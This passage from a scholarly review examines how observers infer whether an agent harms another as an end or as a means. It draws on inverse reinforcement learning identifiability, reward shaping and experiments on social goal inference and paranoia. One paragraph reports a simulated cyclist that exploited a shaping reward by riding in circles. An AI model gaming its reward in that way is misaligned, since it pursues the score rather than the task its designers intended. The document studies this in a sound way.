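As before, A's behaviour distinguishes harm as a means from harm as an end when B is moving away that evening whether or not he eats. Suppose A knows this, so he gains nothing later by shutting the gate, and the gate is still on the long route. If A only wanted the field, he now shuts the gate with probability 0.12, the same as if the harm were a side effect. If he wants the harm as an end, he still shuts it with probability 0.88.

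After seeing one costly shutting, the observer assigns the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, the last being for harm as an end. If A also shuts the gate on B's last day, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.23 and 0.42. If A takes the other route that day, the probability of harm as an end falls to about 0.01.

Even the shutting isn't decisive, because in this model A takes the worse of the two routes about one time in eight, and the side-effect explanation started out far more probable than the others. The shutting counts for more after a long history. If an observer already assigns probabilities of 0 to side effect, 0.80 to means and 0.20 to end, one such shutting raises the probability of end to 0.65, and a second raises it to 0.93.

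A may also have both motives at once. Let g be his later gain and w his social weight. On the long route, shutting the gate is then better for him than the other route by g − 2w − 2. If he shuts it 88 per cent of the time, this difference must be 2, so

g − 2w = 4

One equation can't determine both g and w. A pure means (g = 4, w = 0), a pure end (g = 0, w = −2) and an even mixture (g = 2, w = −1) all satisfy it. When B is leaving anyway, g drops out and the difference is −2w − 2. With enough such days, the observer could infer w from the shutting rate, which would be 12 per cent if w is 0, 50 per cent if w is −1 and 88 per cent if w is −2.

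### Moving reward along a path

This example is a simple case of a general result about rewards, which came out of an engineering problem. Engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards to help it find its goal sooner, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

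The remedy is potential shaping. One gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it loses again on the way back, so riding in circles earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such an addition never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that it is the only kind of addition with this guarantee, unless one knows more about the environment.

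In a short version of the gate scene, A can shut the gate, eat, or go home, and effort doesn't reduce his reward. One reward function gives him 1 for the food, and another gives him 0.5 for shutting the gate and 0.5 for then eating. Assigning a potential of 0.5 to the state "gate shut, not yet eaten" and 0 to every other state turns the first function into the second.

| What A does | Food only | Shaped reward |
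|---|---|---|
| Shuts the gate, then eats | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Eats without shutting the gate | 1 | 1 |
| Shuts the gate, then goes home hungry | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Goes straight home | 0 | 0 |

The two reward functions rank all four courses of action alike, but someone who read only the first line of the shaped reward might conclude that shutting the gate gave A half his satisfaction. A positive reward for a harmful act therefore does not by itself establish that the agent wants the harm as an end.

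The proof is short. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the values of all the actions available in a state doesn't change their order, so a perfect planner still prefers the same actions. It doesn't change the differences between the values either, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

Potential shaping can also make harm as a means look like harm as an end. In the earlier example, A gains 4 from having the field to himself. If the state "B gone" is given a potential of 4, shaping adds 4 when B leaves and takes 4 away once A is enjoying the empty field. A then receives his whole extra reward for B's departure and none for the field.

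A shaped reward for B's departure remains safe to use when the scene changes. When B is leaving anyway, A gets the reward of 4 whichever route he takes, so it doesn't affect his choice, and the model correctly predicts a 0.12 probability that A shuts the gate.

But researchers often define rewards over states and actions only, leaving out what happens next. Since B always left after A shut the gate, they would assign the 4 to the action "take the gate route". On B's last day, the model would then still give A 4 for shutting the gate and predict 0.88, because the 4 includes a consequence that the action no longer has. In this form, an A who wants the field and an A who wants B to suffer have identical rewards.

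### What unlimited observation leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom the observer has. They assume the best possible conditions, in which the observer knows how the environment works, how the agent discounts the future, how noisy its choices are and the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. In their model, the agent also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which makes it choose by a form of softmax. They prove that for any function v whatever, exactly one reward function f produces the observed behaviour and has v as its value function, the total reward that the agent expects from each state onwards:

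f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

λ measures the noise and corresponds to 1/β. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

The formula gives both readings of the gate scene. When the gate is on the long route, A takes that route with probability 0.88, which has a logarithm of −0.13. Assume that v is 6.13 at the start and γ is 1. If the observer supposes that A values the state "B gone" at 4, the reward for taking the gate route is −0.13 + 6.13 − 4 = 2, which is the food minus the walk, so the harm is a means. If the observer supposes that A values that state at 0, the reward is 6, which includes a bonus of 4 for the harm, so the harm is an end. The observer could equally choose 10, which makes the reward −4, and conclude that A strongly dislikes going through the gate but places a high value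 on B being gone.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour determines only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour reflects the sum of the agent's immediate reward and the reward it expects later, and doesn't show how the sum is divided between them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended results of this kind to continuous states and actions, such as positions in a real field.

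One way round the problem is to add a convention that picks one reward function out of the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats this normalisation as choosing one representative from a class of rewards that would all produce the same behaviour. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, an approach that Kang traces to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar. This may be harmless when the action is something like leaving a machine alone, but in the gate scene the assumption determines the answer. If the researcher sets the reward for whatever A does in the empty field to 0, the method will return a unique answer, harm as an end, because of that choice.

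Preferring simple rewards doesn't help here either. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from one place to another and may like the second or dislike the first. The paper narrows the choice by looking for rewards that seldom change over time or depend on few features. Both explanations of A's behaviour add a single reward of 4 that never changes, so neither is simpler.

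The ambiguity grows when rewards can depend on what happens after an action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that behaviour then depends only on the average reward over the possible outcomes. If B leaves half the time after A shuts him out, A will behave the same whether he gets 4 in either case or 8 if B leaves and nothing if B stays. If B always leaves, any reward for the outcome in which B is shut out but stays fits A's behaviour, because that outcome never happens. Yet that reward would distinguish shutting B out as an end from shutting him out as a means of making him leave.

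### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues then ask what the observer wants to use the reward for. Ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same result for that use. Someone who only wants to know whether A will shut the gate tomorrow, with B still in the field and likely to leave if he goes hungry, can ignore A's motive because both candidates predict 0.88. The motive does matter for predicting what A will do on B's last day, or for judging whether A is spiteful.

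*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026) applies a similar standard to agents who respond to one another. It shows that recovering the exact reward from a single fixed pair of strategies can be impossible, and instead aims for a reward that gives approximately the same best responses as the true one. Such a reward would be enough for B if he only wanted to plan around A, but a single fixed pair of strategies can be too little to recover even this reward.

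Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that when the candidates lead to different results, most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the option with the smallest loss under the worst candidate. Suppose that on B's last day a friend could hold the gate open for him, at a loss of 0.8 to the friend. Without this help, B can expect to lose 0.24 if A only wanted the field, and 1.76 if A wants the harm as an end. If these goals have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, B's expected loss is 0.54, which is less than 0.8, so the friend should not hold the gate. Under the worst-case rule he should, because 1.76 is more than 0.8.

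Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that the observer has no probabilities for the candidates. This makes sense for deciding what to do about A, but it would be a poor way to judge what A is like, because it treats a remote possibility of spite the same as a likely one.

### Adding a second environment

Observing behaviour in a different scene can narrow the set of candidate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, usually determines the reward except for a constant added everywhere, which has no effect on behaviour.

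In the gate scene, a single subtraction gives the value A places on the empty field. When B's departure depends on the gate, A's behaviour reveals his immediate reward for shutting it plus the value of the empty field. When B is leaving anyway, it reveals only the immediate reward.

Differences in patience can also help an observer tell ends from means. Suppose A gets the benefit of the empty field a day later and values tomorrow's rewards at only a quarter of today's. If he wants the field, the later gain is now worth 1 to him and he shuts the gate with probability 0.27. If he wants the harm for itself, he gets it at once and still shuts the gate with probability 0.88. This works only if the observer knows how impatient A is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea for several agents who share a reward but differ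 in their discount factors or surroundings. A shared reward is a strong assumption for people, because a patient neighbour who shuts gates and an impatient one who doesn't may feel differently about B.

The second environment also has to differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test. If some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second would make the shaped rewards identical, the observer can't identify the reward from the two together. For instance, moving A's food to another corner changes his choices, but B still leaves whenever he goes hungry. The shaping that turned a means into an end still works in the new layout, so the observer doesn't learn which it is.

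Small differences between environments help little in practice. Suppose the chance that B leaves after going hungry falls from 1 to 0.9. An A who wants the field then shuts the gate with probability 0.83, compared with 0.88 for an A who wants the harm. The observer could in principle tell them apart, but would need about 320 days on average to shift the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 20. When B is leaving anyway, two days are enough. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when two environments are too alike, small errors in estimating behaviour become large errors in the reward.

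A single environment may be enough for some purposes if it is varied enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small worlds. Rewards learned in one world worked in both, but rewards learned only in the other could fail outside it, even with unlimited feedback. A check on 200 random layouts confirmed that the ambiguity depends on the layout. In a field where B sometimes has to leave for reasons of his own, an observer may see both days when he stays and days when he leaves, without anyone arranging it.

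### Agents who choose badly

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how A turns his wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

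Without some restriction on the planner, any reward can fit A's behaviour. A might want nothing and shut the gate from fixed habit, or he might want only to do what he does at each moment. He might also be the spiteful A with both his wishes and his judgement reversed. This A wishes B well, dislikes food, enjoys effort, and reliably prefers the worse of any two options. In the model he has the opposite reward and a β of −1 instead of 1, so he shuts the gate exactly as often as the spiteful A.

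He also shuts it just as often on B's last day. Malice and perfectly inverted goodwill produce the same behaviour in every environment, so the method that separated means from ends can't tell them apart. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann consider the problem worse than the familiar ambiguity of IRL, which observers can reduce by watching the agent in more environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help tell ends from means. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The explanation that A does whatever he does and wants nothing takes hardly more code than a description of what A does. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs. A sensible account, by contrast, would have to specify every human bias in detail. It would have to include,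 for example, that irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. An accurate account of someone's motives and biases is long, but so is an accurate account of their behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour may well generate it from the motives and biases that produce it in the person. The useless explanations, which have to include a full description of the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. An argument like theirs would also count against simplicity in physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe by a law that everything happens as it does, but few people would give up on simple laws for that reason.

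This reply doesn't answer the argument about reversal, which doesn't depend on how long the sensible account is. The comparison with physics is also less reassuring than it looks. If two theories agree on every possible experiment, a physicist who mainly wants predictions can use either. But someone who wants to blame A, or to give him what he wants, has to choose between two descriptions that agree on every possible action.

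In practice observers rule out the reversed A by assuming that people tend to do what serves their goals, which in the model means a positive β. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They accept that people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, and conclude that people must share such assumptions. Setting β above 0 seems a mild assumption. It excludes a person who means well but systematically does the opposite, while still allowing for the ordinary errors that can make a harmless person look malicious.

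*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to build more realistic models of choice, for example by allowing for people's impatience and attitudes to risk. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn people's biases from data, but met serious practical difficulties.

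Skalse and Abate also mention work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are mistaken about which options an agent has, a mistake that can be catastrophic. Suppose a flood has closed the short route and the observer doesn't know it. A walks the long way through the gate because there is no other way to his food. His choice is no evidence about his motive, so the observer should keep the probability that the harm is a side effect at 0.90. Instead, after five days, the observer puts that probability at less than one in a thousand.

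### Working from past behaviour

A court or a historian can't tell A that B is leaving and then watch what A does, so they have to look for occasions when the supposed further gain was absent. If they suspect that A shut the gate to get the field, they can check what he did on days when B had already arranged to go, when someone else had already claimed the field, or when A himself was about to leave.

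Behaviour near the end of a relationship is often the most informative. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes identify a reward in a single environment if the agent's time there is limited and its wishes stay the same throughout. As the end approaches, the agent has less to gain in the future, and the change in its behaviour shows how much the future mattered. If A shut the gate to drive B out, he has no reason to walk the long way round on his last day in the field. The observer must also know what, if anything, A expects to keep after he leaves, such as a reputation among the neighbours.

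The investigator also has to count the occasions when A could have harmed B with nothing else to gain and didn't. Suppose B was leaving anyway on ten days, and the records show that A shut the gate on one of them. If A only ever wanted the field, he would be expected to shut the gate by mistake on about one of those days, with a 72 per cent chance of doing so at least once. If he wanted the harm as an end, he would shut it on about nine. Complaints and court files record the day the gate was shut and rarely mention the other nine, so an investigator who relies on them could conclude from A's one mistake that he wanted the harm as an end.

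The inference also requires that A knew he had nothing to gain. If there is an even chance that nobody told him B was leaving, an A who wants the field shuts the gate with probability 0.50 instead of 0.12. In the earlier example, where A shut the gate once at a loss to himself and again on B's last day, the probability of harm as an end would then rise to only 0.24 instead of 0.42.

Sometimes the record has no such occasions. Economists face the same difficulty when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long, with so little change, that researchers had no period of low taxes to study. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used a model to calculate what they would do under a lower one. Such a calculation is only as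 reliable as the assumptions that replace the missing data. If hunger always drove B away and A always profited, an observer can't learn from the record whether A would have shut the gate without profiting, and is left with the prior ratio of four to one.

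## Experiments in which adults judge what agents want

When behaviour fits more than one motive, an observer has to rely on a prior. Only experiments can show which priors people have, and whether they reason this way at all. Ullman and colleagues compared their inverse planner with 20 adults, who watched short videos of the maze and chose each circle's goal from a list. If people infer goals by something like inverse planning, their answers should change at the same moments in a scene as the model's probabilities.

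### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman and colleagues made 24 scenarios, each 16 frames long. Each scenario took place in a maze with a flower and a tree, and half of the mazes also contained a boulder. The large circle, A, could push both the boulder and the small circle, B. A's moves always succeeded, while B's failed about 40 per cent of the time. Participants saw each scenario in full and in three shorter versions that stopped before or after a crucial move, which made 96 videos. The circles changed colour from video to video, and the researchers told participants that each video showed new agents, so a judgment about one video should not have carried over to the next.

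Participants judged whether B's goal was the flower or the tree, and whether A's goal was the flower, the tree, helping B or hindering him. They also rated their confidence, and the researchers gave confident answers more weight in the average for each video. The researchers deliberately varied how A helped. A could push B towards his goal, move a boulder out of his way or step aside for him, so anyone looking for one typical movement would miss the other kinds of helping.

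To test whether viewers need to think about goals, the researchers also built a cue-based model, which classifies an interaction from visible features alone. It used ten cues: how far A had just moved and how that had changed, A's distance from the flower, the tree and B, the change in each of those distances, and B's distance from the flower and the tree. These cues included nearly all the usable ones from a 1999 model by Blythe, Todd and Miller. A regression weighted the cues to match the participants' answers as closely as possible. The inverse planner gave all four of A's possible goals the same prior probability.

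The table shows the correlation between each model's probabilities and the averaged answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

| Judgments compared | Inverse planner | Cue-based model |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, all videos | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Social goal or object goal | 0.84 | 0.84 |
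| Help or hinder, within social goals | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All goals, full videos only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Overall, the cue-based model did nearly as well as the inverse planner, and it did better on the flower and the tree. It also separated social goals from object goals equally well, probably because an A who moves away from both objects is likely to want neither. But it was poor at telling helping from hindering. In many videos where people were almost sure which one they were watching, it gave both about the same probability.

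In one scenario, A walks onto the flower, steps off it and blocks B's way. If A had wanted the flower, it would have stayed there, so the step off was strong evidence of hindering for both the participants and the inverse planner. The cue-based model also shifted towards hindering, but eight frames later it still favoured neither hindering nor helping.

The choice of cues may explain some of this. The ten cues leave out where B was heading before A reached him, which often determines whether a push helps or hinders. A cue-based model with that information might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these ten cues than against cue-based models in general.

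The cue-based model also generalized poorly to new scenes. With ten cues and four possible answers, the regression has 33 adjustable parameters, enough to fit the peculiarities of particular videos. When the researchers fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation was only 0.42. When they did the reverse, it was 0.36. The inverse planner had far fewer adjustable parameters, though the researchers chose the ranges of rewards and social weights to suit the videos.

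These correlations compare averaged choices with the model's probabilities, which makes sense only if people choose answers in proportion to their beliefs, or if their beliefs differ in the way the probabilities suggest. If all 20 participants had thought hindering 60 per cent likely and picked the most likely answer, the average for hindering would have been 1, not 0.6. A correlation also ignores overall levels. It would still be perfect if people always gave hindering half the probability that the model did, so it is a weak test of whether people share the model's prior.

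### Where people and the inverse planner disagreed

Most disagreements between people and the inverse planner came early in a scene. In scenario 5, B is trying to reach the flower and stands at the entrance to the room that contains it. A comes up from below, pushes B one step towards the flower, then goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the inverse planner did not, because B was so close to the flower that a helpful A could have stood still and saved the effort.

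One explanation is that the goal space was too small. A may have wanted the tree and been happy to give B a push on the way, but neither the model nor the list of answers allowed both goals. Another is that people give credit for a friendly gesture even when it achieves little, whereas the model's helper is rewarded only for what B gains. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

After the full videos, people and the inverse planner favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. In the other, both were nearly undecided between hindering and wanting the flower. Here too, people had to choose between listed goals that A could have had together, since he might have wanted the flower and also been pleased to keep B away from it.

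Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, rebuilt the model without this restriction. Their scenes show a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen with a pink tile and a green tile. The robot can want either tile or neither. Separately, it has a social weight towards the cheese, between −3 and 3. In one animation, a robot with a negative weight blocks the cheese by moving to the green tile. An onlooker can't tell whether it means to hinder the cheese or just wants the tile.

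Chandra and colleagues then used a computer to search for animations in which the inverse planner would assign the highest probability to the robot hindering. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way to the green tile. The robot never steps on the tile itself, which rules out the innocent explanation that it was only trying to get there.

They showed both types of animation to 98 adults, who could answer that the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that the animation was unclear. On average, 62 per cent of viewers saw hindering in the animations designed to show it, but only 29 per cent saw it when a hindering robot pursued its goals as efficiently as it could. For helping, the figures were 73 and 6 per cent. When the model infers helping or hindering from a robot's behaviour, people therefore tend to see it too. Designing new animations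 is a harder test of the model than matching people's answers to existing videos. The low figures for the efficient robots partly reflect scenes in which the robot and the cheese hardly met. Even so, people don't seem to see hindering readily when they can answer "indifferent", which is close to calling the harm a side effect.

### The same movements in different surroundings

A year before the maze experiment, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) compared cues with planning more directly in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, using the simpler goals of approaching and avoiding. Twenty members of the MIT community watched a red dot and a green dot, introduced as aliens, take a few steps in a walled enclosure. For each dot, they answered that it was approaching the other, that it was avoiding the other or that they couldn't tell. Some scenes showed exactly the same movements and differed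 only in the position of a gap in the wall.

People's judgments depended on where the gap was. When the red dot had an exit right behind it but moved towards the green dot, people were confident that it was approaching, presumably because a dot that wanted to escape would have used the exit. Without that exit they were unsure, since the same movement made sense for either goal. The planning model predicted these changes. The cue-based models used only whether a movement brought the dots closer together, so their predictions were the same wherever the gap was.

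Baker and colleagues also tried two versions of the planning model. In the first, each dot expects the other to move at random. In the second, each dot predicts the other's movements from the other's goal. The two versions made similar predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether viewers think about what one dot believes about the other. This matters for hindering, because an agent can't deliberately frustrate a goal without some idea of what that goal is. The researchers also told participants that all combinations of goals were equally likely. That justified the model's equal priors, but the study therefore can't show what people would have assumed on their own.

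Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the longest list of goals in these experiments. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, they asked 200 adults to choose each agent's goal from 36 options. There were 100 animations, and 20 people judged each animation. The agents push discs around an area with a coloured landmark in each corner. In "competing" scenes, both agents want the same disc but in different corners. In "opposing" scenes, one agent's goal is to stop the other from reaching its goal.

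The difference between rivalry and hindering is close to the difference between harm as a side effect and intended harm. A rival would keep pulling the disc to its own corner even if the disc could never reach the other agent's corner, whereas a hinderer would have no reason to. In competing scenes, people chose the right goal 76 per cent of the time. The inverse planner, which included a simulation of the physics, did so 59 per cent of the time (margin of error 41 to 77 per cent). It often misclassified rivalry as hindering. In one scene, the green agent steals a disc to take to its own corner, and the model assigned some probability to the green agent wanting to keep the disc out of the red agent's corner.

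So people can often recognise a rival when the list includes that option, and they seem to do it better than the model. The list still doesn't cover reasons for hindering. One option, getting the blue disc away from the yellow landmark, fits both an agent who wants to spoil the other's plan and one who dislikes seeing the disc there. Participants also labelled each relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial, but the researchers counted both rivals and hinderers as adversarial.

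In Ying and colleagues' study, a neural network learned from the movements in several hundred similar animations and was free to find its own cues. It failed to identify the relationship in any competing scene, and often mistook competition for collaboration, perhaps because two agents tugging at a disc look much like two agents carrying it. More training might have helped, but the result also weakens the objection that Ullman and colleagues simply chose the wrong cues.

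The best argument for cues is that people see chasing or helping almost at once, while an inverse planner has to work through many possible plans. Ying and colleagues accept that their model probably doesn't describe how people make such quick judgments, and suggest that a fast process could learn to give the same answers as the slow calculation. Both sides could then be right, because viewers would be using cues they had learned to interpret in light of goals and surroundings. The experiments give good evidence that people's answers depend on goals and surroundings, but much weaker evidence about how people reach those answers.

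### Adding relationships

Outside a maze, people may avoid an action because it is awkward as well as because it takes effort. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) included awkwardness in an inverse planning model and tested it in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. The experiments used written stories. In one, two people at a basketball game have enough cash for only one hot dog. They can go without, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or take turns biting it.

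In some of the experiments, participants knew how close the two people were and judged how much they wanted the food. In others, they knew how much the two wanted it and judged how close they were. Four of the six also asked about the effort needed for the less intimate option, such as finding a knife. The model subtracts both effort and discomfort from the value of an action, where

discomfort = w × risk × (1 − I)^γ

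Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, from 0 to 1. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 (most formal) to 1 (most intimate). The numbers w and γ set how much discomfort matters and how it falls as intimacy grows.

In the first experiment, the best-fitting values were 4.24 for w and 0.68 for γ. If biting the same hot dog has a risk of 1 and takes no effort, the discomfort is 4.24 for two people with an intimacy of 0 and 0.89 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. Getting the food is worth up to 9.01, depending on how much they want it. Sharing is therefore better than going without once desire passes about 47 per cent of its maximum for the first pair and about 10 per cent for the couple. This makes sharing stronger evidence of hunger in a formal relationship, and participants judged it that way. They also took a refusal to share as stronger evidence of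 low desire when the two people were close.

Participants also weighed competing explanations when judging how close two people were. Biting the same food suggested intimacy, but less so if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. By the same reasoning, an onlooker who learns that A profits from B's loss should be less inclined to infer spite. But none of the experiments tested a hindering goal, so they don't show whether people reason this way about harm.

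Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions. One left out discomfort, as earlier inverse planners had done. The other kept only discomfort, without reward or effort, and so treated risky sharing as a direct sign of intimacy. Averaged over scenarios, the full model's correlations with people's judgments were 0.991 for the two experiments on desire for food, 0.987 for the two on relationships and 0.988 for the two with stories that weren't about food. Because participants' judgments varied, a model could have reached a correlation of at most about 0.997.

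Many of the comparisons with the reduced versions were bound to favour the full model, because a model without discomfort can't infer intimacy and a model with only discomfort can't infer desire or effort. Only four of the six experiments had a reduced version that could make all the judgments participants made. For those four, the table shows how many times as probable a typical participant's answers were under the full model as under a reduced version, for stories not used in the fitting.

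| What participants inferred | Reduced version | Lead of the final model | Lead of the preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for food | No discomfort | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Desire for food, and effort | No discomfort | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| Relationship, from sharing food | Only discomfort | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Desire for other things, and effort | No discomfort | 1.16 | 0.97 |

The last two columns differ because Chen and colleagues revised the model after examining its errors. When an action is surprising, the revised model gives more weight to alternative actions relevant to the question. They also changed which alternatives the version without discomfort considered. Under the preregistered plan, the full model was not clearly better in the two experiments with a figure of 0.97. The plan also made this kind of measure the main one, but the researchers later made the correlations the main measure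 instead.

They disclose these changes and argue, reasonably, that the measure in the table misses the differences between conditions that interest them most. People's judgments clearly varied with the relationship, while the predictions of the model without discomfort hardly did. The evidence for the full model therefore comes mainly from the pattern of average judgments. The full model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the simpler versions, where those could compete.

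The full model did pass a test similar to the one that the cue-based model failed in the maze experiment. A single set of weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgments about sharing a hairbrush, a bed or a secret, with a correlation of 0.977. Refitting the weights to the new stories raised the correlation only to 0.988.

### Asking about motives

None of these results shows that people see harm as an end in itself. In the maze experiment, participants would have answered "hinder" whether they thought A enjoyed B's failure, thought A wanted B out of the room, or didn't wonder why A was in the way. The inverse planner's good fit doesn't show this either, since A could make the same moves if it expected some later benefit.

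To learn how people interpret the harm, researchers have to give them possible motives to rate. *Paranoia and the social representation of others* (Raihani and Bell, 2017) did this with a money game. One player, the dictator, either splits 50 cents equally with a second player or keeps it all, and the second player can't respond. Nearly 2,400 people took part online, either as the second player or as an observer. After learning what the dictator had done, they rated from 1 to 100 how much the dictator wanted to earn more and, separately, how much the dictator wanted to reduce the second player's bonus.

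Across fair and unfair dictators, the average rating was 72.5 for wanting to earn more and 20.5 for wanting to reduce the second player's bonus. People gave higher ratings for harmful intent when the dictator was unfair, and also when the dictator took money from the second player instead of declining to give it, even though the payments were the same. But they mostly explained the dictators' choices by self-interest, which makes the second player's loss a side effect. Because the game ends after the dictator's choice, reducing the bonus could serve few further goals. The rating for wanting to reduce it is therefore a better measure of whether people think the dictator wants harm for its own sake than the answer "hinder" is in the maze.

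Separate ratings of self-interest and harmful intent also let people report both motives, which a forced choice between the two would not. Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020) found in *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference* that, in games with several rounds, both ratings rose as dictators became less fair.

People who had reported more paranoid thoughts in a questionnaire several days earlier gave higher ratings for harmful intent. This effect was just as strong among observers as among people who had lost money themselves, although Raihani and Bell had expected it to be strongest among those who had lost money. Paranoia had no such general effect on ratings of self-interest.

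A difference in priors could produce this result, as it did for the two observers of the gate. In *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020) built a Bayesian model with a separate prior for each motive and fitted it to 1,754 people's ratings over 18 rounds. The model typically gave a participant's pair of ratings a probability of about 7 per cent, whereas guessing would give 1.2 per cent. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (2022) reports that paranoia was associated with a stronger prior for harmful intent but not for self-interest.

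Horita (2023), in *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, asked what people expect before they see any choice. In his version of the dictator game, the dictator could cut the other player's payment from 50 cents to 10 without gaining anything. For some dictators, this also cut their own payment by 10 cents. The other players expected 36 per cent of dictators to choose the harmful option when it was costly and 40 per cent when it was free. The actual figures were 1.6 per cent (4 of 243) and 3.4 per cent (8 of 235).

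Some of this pessimism may come from the slider people used to give their estimates, which started at 50 per cent. But their decisions with real money were broadly consistent with those estimates. Between a quarter and a third of them took a guaranteed 30 cents instead of relying on the dictator, a choice that earns more on average only if the chance of harm is above 50 per cent.

The maze model's prior of one in four for hindering may therefore be closer to what people expect of strangers than to how strangers behave. The comparison is rough, because one case involves a choice between two payments and the other a choice among four goals. People may also choose the harmful option without wanting the other player to lose for its own sake. Horita describes those who choose it as competitors, who want to maximise the difference between their own payment and the other player's. A competitor would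 have no reason to reduce the other player's payment if doing so reduced his own by the same amount, but a sufficiently spiteful person would.

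## Experiments on why people harm

Paying to reduce another person's payment is good evidence of spite only if the payer gains nothing from it later. The dictator game removes most possible gains because the second player can't bargain or retaliate. If the two players also never meet again and nobody else learns of the choice, the dictator can't use the loss to drive the other player away or to build a reputation for toughness. In the gate scene, this would be like watching A only on days when B is leaving anyway.

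### Choosing between two payments

In the 2026 revision of *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis used a version of the game with two options. Each option gives each player between 1 and 5 points, which a computer draws at random, so there are 625 possible games. This variety helps to separate motives that can look the same when a player divides a fixed sum. If he keeps the larger part, giving more to the other player always narrows the gap between them, so his choice doesn't show whether he wishes the other well or just likes equality.

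In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of computer-controlled players with fixed preferences. When choosing, one player added the other player's points to its own, one ignored them, and a competitive one subtracted them. The table shows which of these three would choose an option, based on how it changes both players' points compared with the alternative.

| Change for the chooser | Change for the other player | Adds the other's points | Ignores them | Subtracts them |
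|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −2 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| +2 | −4 | Refuses | Takes it | Takes it |
| −2 | −4 | Refuses | Refuses | Takes it |

Only the bottom row shows a player paying to harm another. Even this player may want to be ahead more than it wants the other to lose. Suppose a chooser values his own points and also his lead, which he multiplies by c:

own + c × (own − other) = (1 + c) × own − c × other

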